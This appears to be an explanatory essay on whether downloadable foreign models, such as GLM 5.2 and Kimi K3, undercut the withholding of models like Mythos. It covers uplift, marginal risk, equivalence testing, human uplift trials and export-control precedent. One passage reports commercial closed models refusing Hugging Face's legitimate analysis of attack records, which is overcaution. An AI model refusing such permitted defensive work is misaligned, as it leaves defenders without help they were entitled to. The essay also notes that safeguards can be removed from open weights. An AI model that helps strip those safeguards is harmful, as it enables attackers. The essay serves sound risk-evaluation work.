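# Whether foreign substitutes for withheld AI models carry the same misuse risk

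## The claim that withholding a model only moves the risk abroad

AI developers and governments sometimes withhold a model, or some form of access to it, from the public because they fear misuse. A prominent case is Claude Mythos, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recounts that Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and could chain the steps of an attack together on its own. Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations, to give defenders a head start. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) publish capable models that anyone can download. The substitute for a withheld model like Mythos is the available model or system that someone without access would most likely use for the same task. How much withholding the model improves safety depends on what that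 substitute can do.

### The substitution claim and its rival

The substitution claim is that withholding a domestic model denies attackers nothing if they can download a comparable foreign one. This is compatible with the withheld model being dangerous, because attackers need only an adequate tool. R Street reports that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same codebases by running several older, freely available models in parallel. Those models were American, so a substitute doesn't have to come from abroad. In June Z.ai released GLM 5.2, which R Street places within one percentage point of the leading US models at roughly a fifth of the price. Hackers on Russian-language platforms were soon discussing how to remove its safety controls.

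Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restriction may make matters worse, because people who lose a supervised provider move to places where nobody can audit what they do. Gomes's evidence concerns smuggled chips and office workers who use AI tools their employers prohibit. It makes displacement plausible in general but shows little about how attackers behave.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses the claim as a formula. Let *q* be the useful capability that an immediate release would give some actor, and λ the yearly rate at which that actor would find an adequate substitute if the model stayed restricted. If the rate is constant, the chance that the actor still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), so release then adds an expected *q* × e^(−λt). With Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, restriction still denies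 them about 39 per cent of the capability after one year and 15 per cent after two. If they have a substitute from the first day, restriction denies them nothing and may well take a tool from defenders. The rates are assumptions, and Commey lists the time sophisticated actors need to find a substitute among the quantities nobody has measured.

This argument depends on the substitute being "adequate". The opposing claim is that a substitute can match the withheld model on a benchmark and still differ in what it can do for an attacker, in its safeguards and in how it fails. Commey's model treats access as all or nothing, which Commey acknowledges is a simplification, because one model may replace another for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion. Running the substitute can also be hard. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, but it recommends at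 least 64 accelerator chips to run them, so most individuals cannot run the model privately. The calculation above was also for sophisticated attackers. Commey sets λ close to zero for opportunistic attackers, who will not look for alternatives, so restriction denies them nearly all of *q*.

For some tasks, the substitute could also be more dangerous than the withheld model. After an AI agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack records. The models refused because their safeguards treated real attack code as an attempt to attack. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, running on its own machines. Commey cautions that nobody ran a matched comparison, so the incident can't be used to estimate refusal rates. Still, an attacker who runs GLM 5.2 privately escapes the provider controls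 that hindered the defenders.

Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber-related data from the training material for a recent model, which still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. Under the substitution claim, that small gap more or less settles that the two models carry the same misuse risk. Under the rival claim, the missing data might still make a difference on tasks outside the benchmark, and only a test on such tasks can decide whether it does.

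The supply of foreign substitutes is less certain than the substitution claim requires. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's July speech encouraged open source in one of its four points and called for security and controllability in the next. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would restrict or ban the export of 40 technologies, including AI. It was still a proposal a month later, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, write that the draft would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and that models China deems "world-leading" could face limits on use abroad. Alibaba had by then unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model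 without downloadable weights. None of this affects the copies people already have, so it matters more for the next generation of substitutes than for the present one.

### Open and closed models, uplift and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3. Users reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through an interface that its developer or a host controls. An open-source model, properly defined, also includes the training data and code. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart: more people can access them, users can customise them more, users can run them locally, developers can't take them back, and developers can't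 monitor their use. In practice access varies by degrees, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places hosted access between purely internal use and full release.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in 100 people of a given skill level can build a working exploit with a search engine, 23 can with a downloadable foreign model, and 25 can with the withheld model. The withheld model then gives an uplift of 15 percentage points over the search engine, and the foreign model gives 13.

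Marginal risk is the risk that making a model available adds to the risk from everything already available. In the example, releasing the withheld model adds only two points for people who already use the substitute, but the full fifteen for people who would never have looked for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a broad consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for judging openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap, accessible abilities, but warns that comparing the model with what is already available on release day does not show how much harm it could do later, because users can keep training it.

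Model-level safeguards are trained into the model, which learns, for example, to refuse requests for ransomware. System-level safeguards run around the model, as when a host's classifier detects such a request, blocks the answer and flags the account for a ban. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit its rate, detect odd activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host can do none of this with a downloaded copy. A developer can publish its classifiers along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off.

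Model-level safeguards are copied along with the weights and remain in place at least until someone trains them away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that they are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, but notes that many users lack the skill or motive to do so. Removable safeguards may therefore stop a casual misuser but not a determined one. This is another reason to consider particular attackers before considering models.

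### Four kinds of withholding

"Withholding" covers several different acts, and what would have happened otherwise is not the same for each of them.

A developer can withhold a model by not training it, or by delaying the training. Anthropic has moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January for safety reasons, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. How much such a delay reduces risk depends on when someone else would train an equally capable model. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that if US companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that do not slow down will pull ahead. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight systems perform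 about as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months before, and a two-month postponement is shorter than that lag. Not training a model also prevents others from stealing it or distilling it (training another model on its outputs), which other kinds of withholding leave possible.

Keeping the weights closed is a much smaller step. The public can still use the model under the host's safeguards, so the evaluator has to ask what an attacker would gain from having the weights, which is mainly privacy and the ability to remove refusals. A foreign open-weight model already offers both, though it may be less capable. DeepSeek has made this comparison company policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful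 manipulation and loss of control. If a model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in one of these areas, DeepSeek may publish it after the usual safety assessment. A model that equals or beats the strongest open one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the frontier of closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence that it falls below the company's red lines by a sufficient margin. The bottom tier turns the substitution claim into a rule, while the top tier means that a foreign substitute may also be withheld.

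When a developer limits access to selected users, as with Mythos, it is betting that these defenders will repair their systems before attackers find another tool. Commey calculates the odds for a one-year window in which defenders need two years on average to deploy protection and attackers need three months to find a substitute. The defenders finish first about 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited window would barely improve their odds. An evaluator therefore learns little from the length of the window alone, and needs to know how quickly defenders deploy protection and how quickly attackers find substitutes. The evaluator should also ask what defenders outside the selected group use in the meantime.

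The last kind is suspending a model already in public use, as the US government did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. By then users have built tools around the model and may have saved enough of its outputs to distil it, so the right baseline is a world where people have already had it for a while. Only closed models can be suspended, because copies of an open-weight model already in circulation keep working even if the developer asks websites to stop distributing it.

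### Positions on whether restriction works

R Street argues that gating one provider does not control the capability and only decides who can use it easily. It reasons that capability can come from coordinating several weaker models, and that a developer in Jakarta or Nairobi who meets a restriction will use whatever is available, which is increasingly Chinese. The argument is persuasive about ordinary users and about expert teams like those at Vidoc and Aisle, though finding flaws may be easier in code where Mythos has already found some. It is weaker about unskilled attackers, because ease of use may be most of what a model gives them, and R Street grants that gating affects who has easy access.

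Amodei reaches a different view by separating two dangers. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, he says his main concern is that an authoritarian state might build the most powerful models and keep them for its own military and police, a danger that depends on which country builds them. For misuse by attackers, he says, it does not matter whether an open-weight model comes from China or anywhere else. He argues that open weights may raise the risk of misuse because it is very hard to put guardrails on such a model or monitor its use, and nobody can withdraw it. He nevertheless opposes a ban on US businesses using Chinese models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He also doubts that wide access favours defenders. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to roll out. Anthropic sells closed models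 and has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to test his predictions, as he himself asks. That interest does not affect whether released weights can be withdrawn.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) supports open US models on the grounds that outsiders can inspect them, that the guardrails of closed models can obstruct defenders (Hugging Face is again the example), and that people around the world will adopt the best models whatever their origin, so American firms should build open models at least as good as the Chinese ones. Part of this argument relies on two meanings of "secure": free of flaws and hard to misuse. Inspection helps people find flaws in a model, but it does little to limit what an attacker can do with a model that has none. If users moved from a Chinese open-weight model to an equally capable American one whose safeguards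 were as easy to remove, the misuse risk would be about the same.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes applying the same safety tests to US and Chinese models before either reaches the US market, arguing that a regime good enough for domestic models should be good enough for foreign ones. This proposal shares the problem Amodei sees in bans, because a condition on market access binds companies but not an attacker who has already downloaded the weights. Both he and Just Security would still judge a model's risk by its test results rather than its country of origin.

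### What an evaluator has to answer

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it in six steps: specify the threat, analyse the existing risk, analyse the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, judge how hard that risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Comparing a withheld model with its substitute raises more specific questions.

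1. Which attacker and which task are at issue, what kind of withholding is it, and how small a difference in uplift would count as no difference?
2. Which substitute would this attacker actually use, and can they obtain it, run it and afford it?
3. When skilled testers get the most out of both models, does the substitute help as much on the whole task as the withheld model does?
4. How much more dangerous could each model become if an attacker trained it further for harm?
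5. What did each developer remove from the training data, and does the gap show in harmful tasks?
6. Which requests does each model refuse as shipped, what does the host add, and where does each model go wrong?
7. How much modification do the refusals survive?
8. Has somebody already removed them and posted the result, so that an attacker needs no skill to do it?
9. Given all this, how much of the risk that release would have brought is still there through the substitute, for which attackers, and for how long?

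## State the hypothesis and the test for equivalence

An evaluator first has to turn "the substitute is just as dangerous" into a claim that data could refute. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for trials with human participants, in which the hypothesis names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual. For example, an evaluator might test whether people with no security training are more likely to break into a test network within a week using Kimi K3 than using a search engine.

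### Uplift and the difference between two models

Let W be the withheld model, S the substitute and B the tools the attacker already has. The uplift of W is then

U(W) = P(success with W) − P(success with B)

and the uplift of S is defined in the same way. If both uplifts start from the same baseline, subtracting one from the other removes it:

U(W) − U(S) = P(success with W) − P(success with S)

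In the invented example from earlier, 25 per cent of people succeed with the withheld model and 23 per cent with the foreign one, so the difference in uplift is 2 percentage points. An evaluator can therefore compare the models by testing two groups of people, one using each model.

The baseline cancels out only when it is the same in both trials. Suppose one trial finds that W adds 15 points for students who would succeed 10 per cent of the time without it, and another finds that S adds 13 points for professionals who would succeed 40 per cent of the time. Subtracting gives 2 points again, but this can't be taken as the difference between the models for either group, because neither group was tested with both. Ratios are also hard to interpret without the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates earlier trials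 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists uplifts of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Opus 4 and 1.70 times for its Sonnet 4. A reader can't convert these into extra successes without knowing the baseline, since doubling a 1 per cent chance adds 1 point, while doubling a 30 per cent chance adds 30.

A third group with only a search engine is still worth paying for. If people do equally well with W, with S and with a search engine, AI may make no difference to that task, and the match between W and S is weak evidence about how they compare on tasks where AI does help.

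If W is released, an attacker can use both W and S, perhaps having one check the other's work. The effect of releasing W is therefore P(success with W and S together) − P(success with S), which could be large even if the two models are equally useful separately. A trial can measure this effect by giving one group S and the other group both models.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

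An ordinary significance test assumes that two groups do not differ and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. A *p*-value above 0.05 means that the data are not very surprising. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this can happen because there is no meaningful difference, or because there is one and the study was too small or its measurements too variable to detect it.

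Suppose twenty people use each model, and five succeed with W but only two with S. The withheld model has produced two and a half times as many successes, yet Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.41. A developer could correctly report "no significant difference" but would have shown almost nothing about whether the models are equivalent. Recruiting fewer people would make this result more likely, so a developer who wanted it could run a smaller study. Some early evidence on uplift also comes from small samples. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a 2024 experiment in which 15 small teams planned attacks with or without a language model. The experiment found no significant uplift (*p* = 0.64), but with so few teams it could easily have missed a real one.

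Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The evaluator assumes that the models differ by at least some margin *d*, and claims equivalence only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST:

1. Fix *d*, the equivalence margin, before collecting data.
2. Test whether the data rule out that W beats S by *d* or more.
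3. Test whether the data rule out that S beats W by *d* or more.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, each at the 5 per cent level.

The evaluator can reach the same decision by computing the 90 per cent confidence interval for P(success with W) − P(success with S) and claiming equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −*d* and *d*. The interval is 90 per cent rather than the usual 95 because each of the two tests leaves out 5 per cent at one end. A small trial usually produces an interval wide enough to cross one of the margins, so recruiting fewer people no longer helps a developer who wants to claim that nothing has changed.

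Statistics can't show that a difference is exactly zero, as Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests*. TOST can show only that the difference is smaller than *d*, so an evaluator has to choose *d* before seeing the confidence interval. Otherwise, the evaluator could always choose a margin wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, calculated its margins from the data, so it treats them only as bounds on what the data exclude and doesn't declare equivalence.

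### When a one-sided question is the right one

The two-sided test suits the claim that two models carry the same risk. A regulator might need this test to decide whether the same rules should apply to both, or whether moving users from W to S would increase the risk of misuse.

A developer deciding whether to withhold W usually needs to know only whether W would add more than *d* to what attackers can already do with S. If S is much more useful to attackers than W, the models are not equivalent, but withholding W still denies very little to anyone who has S. To show that W adds less than *d*, the evaluator needs only the second step of the procedure, and the upper end of the 90 per cent interval has to fall below *d*. Lakens recommends a single test of this kind when the prediction concerns only one bound.

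The two questions can have different answers for the same data. With a margin of 5 points, some possible results are:

| 90% interval for W minus S, in points | Equivalent within 5 points? | Does W add less than 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to +3 | Yes | Yes |
| +1 to +4 | Yes, though W helps slightly more | Yes |
| −12 to −1 | Not shown | Yes |
| −4 to +9 | Not shown | Not shown |
| +6 to +14 | No | No |

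A small trial tends to produce the result in the fourth row, which supports neither releasing W nor withholding it. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. Equivalence testing puts that burden on whoever claims that the substitute makes withholding pointless. This seems right when the harm would be severe and nobody could recall the model after release, but it is more debatable for minor harms, where withholding also deprives defenders of a useful tool.

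### How severity of harm sets the margin

Tomek and colleagues say that there is no universal rule for choosing a margin, and that the choice depends on the context and the consequences of acting on the result. By convention, drug regulators count a generic medicine as equivalent if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of its measured level to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Evaluators of AI misuse have no comparable convention, so they need to justify a margin based on the harm.

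One way to set the margin is to decide how many extra successes a year would be tolerable and divide by *N*, the number of people who attempt the harmful act each year using S. If W would raise their chance of success by *d*, releasing it would add at most *N* × *d* successes a year. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a petty fraud. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the test could miss 50 extra successful frauds a year, which might be acceptable if each costs the victim little. If 20 people a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, the same margin could allow one extra success a year to go undetected, which nobody would accept. Even an evaluator willing to tolerate one extra success in a decade would need a margin of 0.1 ÷ 20, or half a percentage point. These numbers are invented, and real estimates of *N* would be very uncertain, but to do the calculation the evaluator has to state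 how many extra successes the margin permits.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study has enough participants to detect. That may be a sensible start for psychology, but in misuse research it would make the amount of additional harm treated as unimportant depend on the evaluator's budget.

### How many people a trial needs

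Julious and Campbell (2012), in *Tutorial in Biostatistics*, give a formula for the number of people needed in each group when the true success rate is the same in both:

*n* = 2 × (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β⁄₂)² × π(1 − π) ÷ *d*²

Here π is the true success rate and α is the error rate of each one-sided test. The power, 1 − β, is the chance that the trial will establish equivalence if the models really are equivalent. The *z* terms are the corresponding points on the normal curve. With α at 5 per cent and power at 80 per cent they are 1.645 and 1.282, and the square of their sum is about 8.56. For a success rate of 6 per cent and a margin of 5 points, this gives

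*n* = 2 × 8.56 × 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 387

or about 390 people per group. The one-sided question needs fewer, because β replaces β⁄2 in the formula. Since *d* is squared, halving the margin quadruples the number:

| Margin, in points | Per group, two-sided | Per group, one-sided | W's success rate at the margin, if S has 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97 | 70 | 16% |
| 5 | 387 | 279 | 11% |
| 1 | about 9,700 | about 7,000 | 7% |
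| 0.5 | about 38,600 | about 27,900 | 6.5% |

A 10-point margin requires fewer participants, but the last column shows that an attacker who succeeds 6 per cent of the time with S could succeed nearly 16 per cent of the time with W, and the evaluator would still treat the difference as unimportant. The half-point margin from the pathogen example would require more than 77,000 participants, which no laboratory trial could recruit. For the gravest harms, then, a trial of the complete task can't establish equivalence at a defensible margin.

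The table is also optimistic because it assumes that the models are exactly equal. If W's true rate were 8 per cent and S's 6 per cent, they would still be within 5 points, but the trial would need about 890 people per group to show it. The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* warn may be unsuitable for small samples. At a 6 per cent success rate, an evaluator would expect only about six successes in each group of 97. Julious and Campbell advise exact methods when events are this rare.

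### What human trials have shown so far

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative laboratory trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-hazardous stand-ins. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received no training in the techniques.

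The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). The planned test of whether AI improved success gave *p* = 0.759. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI made no difference. They had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and at the much lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

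With these nine successes, the 90 per cent interval for the difference in success rate, AI minus internet, is roughly −8 to +5 points. The trial therefore establishes that AI and the internet are equivalent if the margin is 10 points, but not if it is 5. A margin of 10 points is larger than the whole success rate in either group.

Other measures in the trial point to a modest benefit. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, participants with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In cell culture, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more of the AI group than of the other group reached each of 21 of them.

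The trial can't be used to compare any two models, because participants switched freely among those of three American companies and could not use anyone else's. But it does give an upper bound on W's advantage over a substitute, S. If W raises a novice's chance of success by at most about 5 points over the internet alone, it can't raise it by more than about 5 points over S, unless S leaves people worse off than the internet alone. An evaluator can sometimes answer the one-sided question this way without testing S. The bound here holds only for novices, these tasks and the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Newer models, or people better at using them, might exceed it.

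In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) object more generally to assessments that assume novices will fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. One determined person's success doesn't show how often people who try will succeed, but it is a reason to doubt that a motivated attacker would achieve no more than paid volunteers working fixed hours.

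The hypothesis has to specify the attacker, as a cybersecurity trial for the UK's AI Security Institute illustrates. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the 157 participants had access to AI and that all were set three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, though most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks could not have distinguished a strong model from a weak one. If the estimates of 18 and 5 points are close to the truth, an average over both groups would not describe either group, and a substitute could match W for technical users while falling well short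 of it for novices.

Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed at least three follow-up attempts. These figures therefore measure the model together with its safeguards, whereas Hong and colleagues switched the classifiers off. Either choice is legitimate, but an evaluator comparing W with S has to decide which version of each the attacker would face.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect than the laboratory trial did, on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline they beat experts who had only the internet. The contrast suggests that physical work holds novices back more than missing information does, although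 the participants, scoring and time limits also differed. Participants could again combine several models. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and the researchers report that it had no significant effect on the results, but only 11 per cent of participants used it. The study can't establish that Opus 4 was equivalent to the models already available.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to an American or a Chinese model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the closest one, an uplift trial on biological weapons that compared the model Beam with "a comparable open model" and found no gain in the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity. This is the right kind of comparison because the baseline is another model rather than a search engine. But the finding supports equivalence only if the interval around the difference was narrow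 enough to exclude a margin fixed in advance, and it applies to other substitutes only as far as they resemble the comparison model.

Releasing a model's weights is a go/no-go decision, and a developer who justifies it by saying that the substitute is just as good is making a claim about the size of a difference. That claim needs a hypothesis test, because a description of how people used the two models can't put a limit on the difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which piloted a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concluded, however, that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour and not pursue statistical power, partly because nobody currently uses them for a go/no-go decision. Description can explain why a model helps, and it would be useful in any trial with few successes.

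Recruiting participants who resemble likely attackers is also difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, notes that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many of the attackers they stand in for. If W needs skilful prompting to outperform S, a trial on such employees would exaggerate W's advantage for less skilled attackers.

### Cheaper proxies and what each assumes

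Trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly rely on proxies and have to infer uplift from the results. Even the trials above require such an inference, since they use harmless tasks in place of harmful ones.

Benchmarks, the cheapest test, ask a model a fixed set of questions, often multiple-choice, and count the correct answers. To infer equal uplift from equal scores, an evaluator has to assume that the questions cover whatever stops attackers, that the test isn't so easy or so hard that different models score alike, and that people can draw the knowledge out of both models equally well. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that Beam scored about 16 points below the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, but cautions that higher accuracy alone does not show operational capability. The laboratory trial supports this caution in biology. Hong and colleagues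 chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, and those models still gave people wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Two models may therefore be equally useful in practice despite a gap in scores, or differ in some skill that the benchmark leaves out even when their scores are equal.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to obtain harmful help from a model and judge how useful it is. They can notice a crucial error that a multiple-choice test would miss and ask follow-up questions as an attacker would. The evaluator has to assume that an expert's results indicate what the relevant attacker would get. This is doubtful when the attacker is a novice, because experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If S makes more mistakes than W but an expert easily corrects them, the expert may rate the two as equally useful even though a novice would fail with S. A model's reputation or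 country of origin could also affect the rating, so it is better if the experts don't know which model they are using.

Simulated tasks go further by having the model carry out an entire job, such as breaking into a practice network, with little or no human help. A simulated cyberattack can closely resemble a real one because both happen on computers, though a practice network may lack active defenders. A biology simulation leaves out the laboratory, where most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed. Removing the human can also lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so a simulation may overstate what a novice can achieve by asking the model questions. It is still a fair test for an attacker who lets the model do the whole job.

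An evaluator can run a model through simulations and benchmarks hundreds of times for less than it costs to recruit hundreds of people. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) adapts TOST to such repeated runs, again with a margin fixed before the experiment. Repeated runs may make it affordable to test a margin of 1 percentage point, which would take about 9,700 people per group at a 6 per cent success rate. But running the same ten tasks a thousand times each only gives a precise answer about those ten tasks. To draw conclusions about hacking or virology in general, the evaluator needs many different tasks and has to include the variation between them in the uncertainty.

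A compromise is to run a human trial on one step of the harmful task where attackers usually fail. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on such bottlenecks. If about 60 per cent of people complete the step with either model, a 10-point margin requires around 410 people per group. That is more than five times the size of either group in the laboratory trial, but it is feasible, and a 10-point margin is more informative when the completion rate is 60 per cent than when it is 6. The evaluator must then assume that two models which help equally with the bottleneck also help equally with every other step, including those that become hard only after the attacker gets past it.

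## Choose the substitute and check that users would move to it

Before comparing a withheld model, W, with a substitute, S, an evaluator has to choose S. The foreign model that leads the general rankings could be the wrong choice, because attackers may have reasons to use a different model, which may well be American.

### The most helpful option and the most likely one

An evaluator can begin by listing every system available on the date of the decision, including older domestic models and combinations of models. For a given attacker and task, the evaluator can then rule out systems the attacker can't access, run or afford. The remaining system that would help the attacker most may not be the one the attacker would most likely use.

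Testing the most helpful system first makes sense. If it falls short of W by more than the equivalence margin, withholding W denies this attacker some help, whichever system they use instead. If it comes close to W, the evaluator also has to work out whether the attacker would find and choose it.

The relevant measure of a substitute is its ability in the domain of the harm. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An evaluator who relied on the overall score could have underrated it as a hacking tool. Rankings for office work are even less relevant. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ranks GLM-5.2 third, behind Fable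 5 and Opus 4.8, on a benchmark of producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos.

Some requirements rule a model out completely. According to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, GLM-5.2 accepts only text, and Z.ai had not published the weights of its latest model that handles images. Someone who wanted help interpreting photographs of a failed experiment would need a different model, even if GLM-5.2 answered written questions well.

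Hardware requirements can also rule a model out. GLM-5.2 is a 1.51-terabyte download, and an accelerator chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds about a twentieth of that. Compressing each parameter from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the file to about 380 gigabytes, but that is still too large for an ordinary desktop computer, and the compression may make the model less capable. The compressed version is the one to test if an attacker can run only that version.

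An attacker who lacks the hardware to run a model can pay a company to host it. NVIDIA, an American company, has offered GLM-5.2 through its website since 2 July. Hosted access costs less than buying chips, but the host can monitor requests and close accounts. The evaluator should therefore treat the hosted and downloaded versions of GLM-5.2 as separate substitutes, even though the weights are the same.

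Price and language matter more for some crimes than for others. A fraudster who sends a million messages cares about the cost of each one and about whether the model writes convincing Portuguese. Someone looking for a single flaw in a bank's software might pay fifty times as much for a better answer. Some first guesses might be:

| Attacker and task | What limits the choice | Substitute to test first |
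|---|---|---|
| Fraudster writing messages in bulk | Price and language | A cheap hosted model, possibly an older American one |
| Novice seeking help with malware | No hardware, little skill at prompting | A popular chatbot |
| Criminal group developing exploits | Fear of monitoring | GLM-5.2 or a successor, on rented servers |
| Expert team searching code for flaws | Computing costs | Several older models running in parallel |
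| State intelligence service | Very little | Kimi K3, or a model of its own |

Evidence about real attackers should replace these guesses where it exists. Ding and Anderson report that the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The hackers may have preferred a familiar model to the highest-scoring one, or they may have started before GLM-5.2 existed.

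### A precedent in export-control law

US export-control law already has a test for whether a foreign substitute defeats a restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, calls this "foreign availability". BIS's *Part 768* sets out four criteria, and a product has to meet all of them:

1. Available-in-fact: the country in question produces the product or can obtain it from a third country.
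2. Non-US source: the supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
3. Sufficient quantity: there is enough of the product to make the US control ineffective.
4. Comparable quality: the product resembles the controlled one in key characteristics. These include function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

A company that claims foreign availability submits evidence, such as sales receipts, shipping documents or an independent comparison of the two products. The Secretary of Commerce must decide on the claim within four months of when BIS starts assessing it.

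The criterion of comparable quality applies well to AI models, mainly because it depends on the purpose of the control. If the government restricts a model to prevent cyberattacks, a substitute is comparable when it is about as useful for cyberattacks, even if it knows less history. How easily the refusals can be removed also matters, and the substitute may suit an attacker better than the original in this respect. Technological approach is a poor criterion for misuse. Several older models working in parallel operate quite differently from Mythos, but the difference doesn't matter to an attacker who gets the same list of flaws. As for service life, a model's weights do not wear out, but its knowledge of current software goes out of date.

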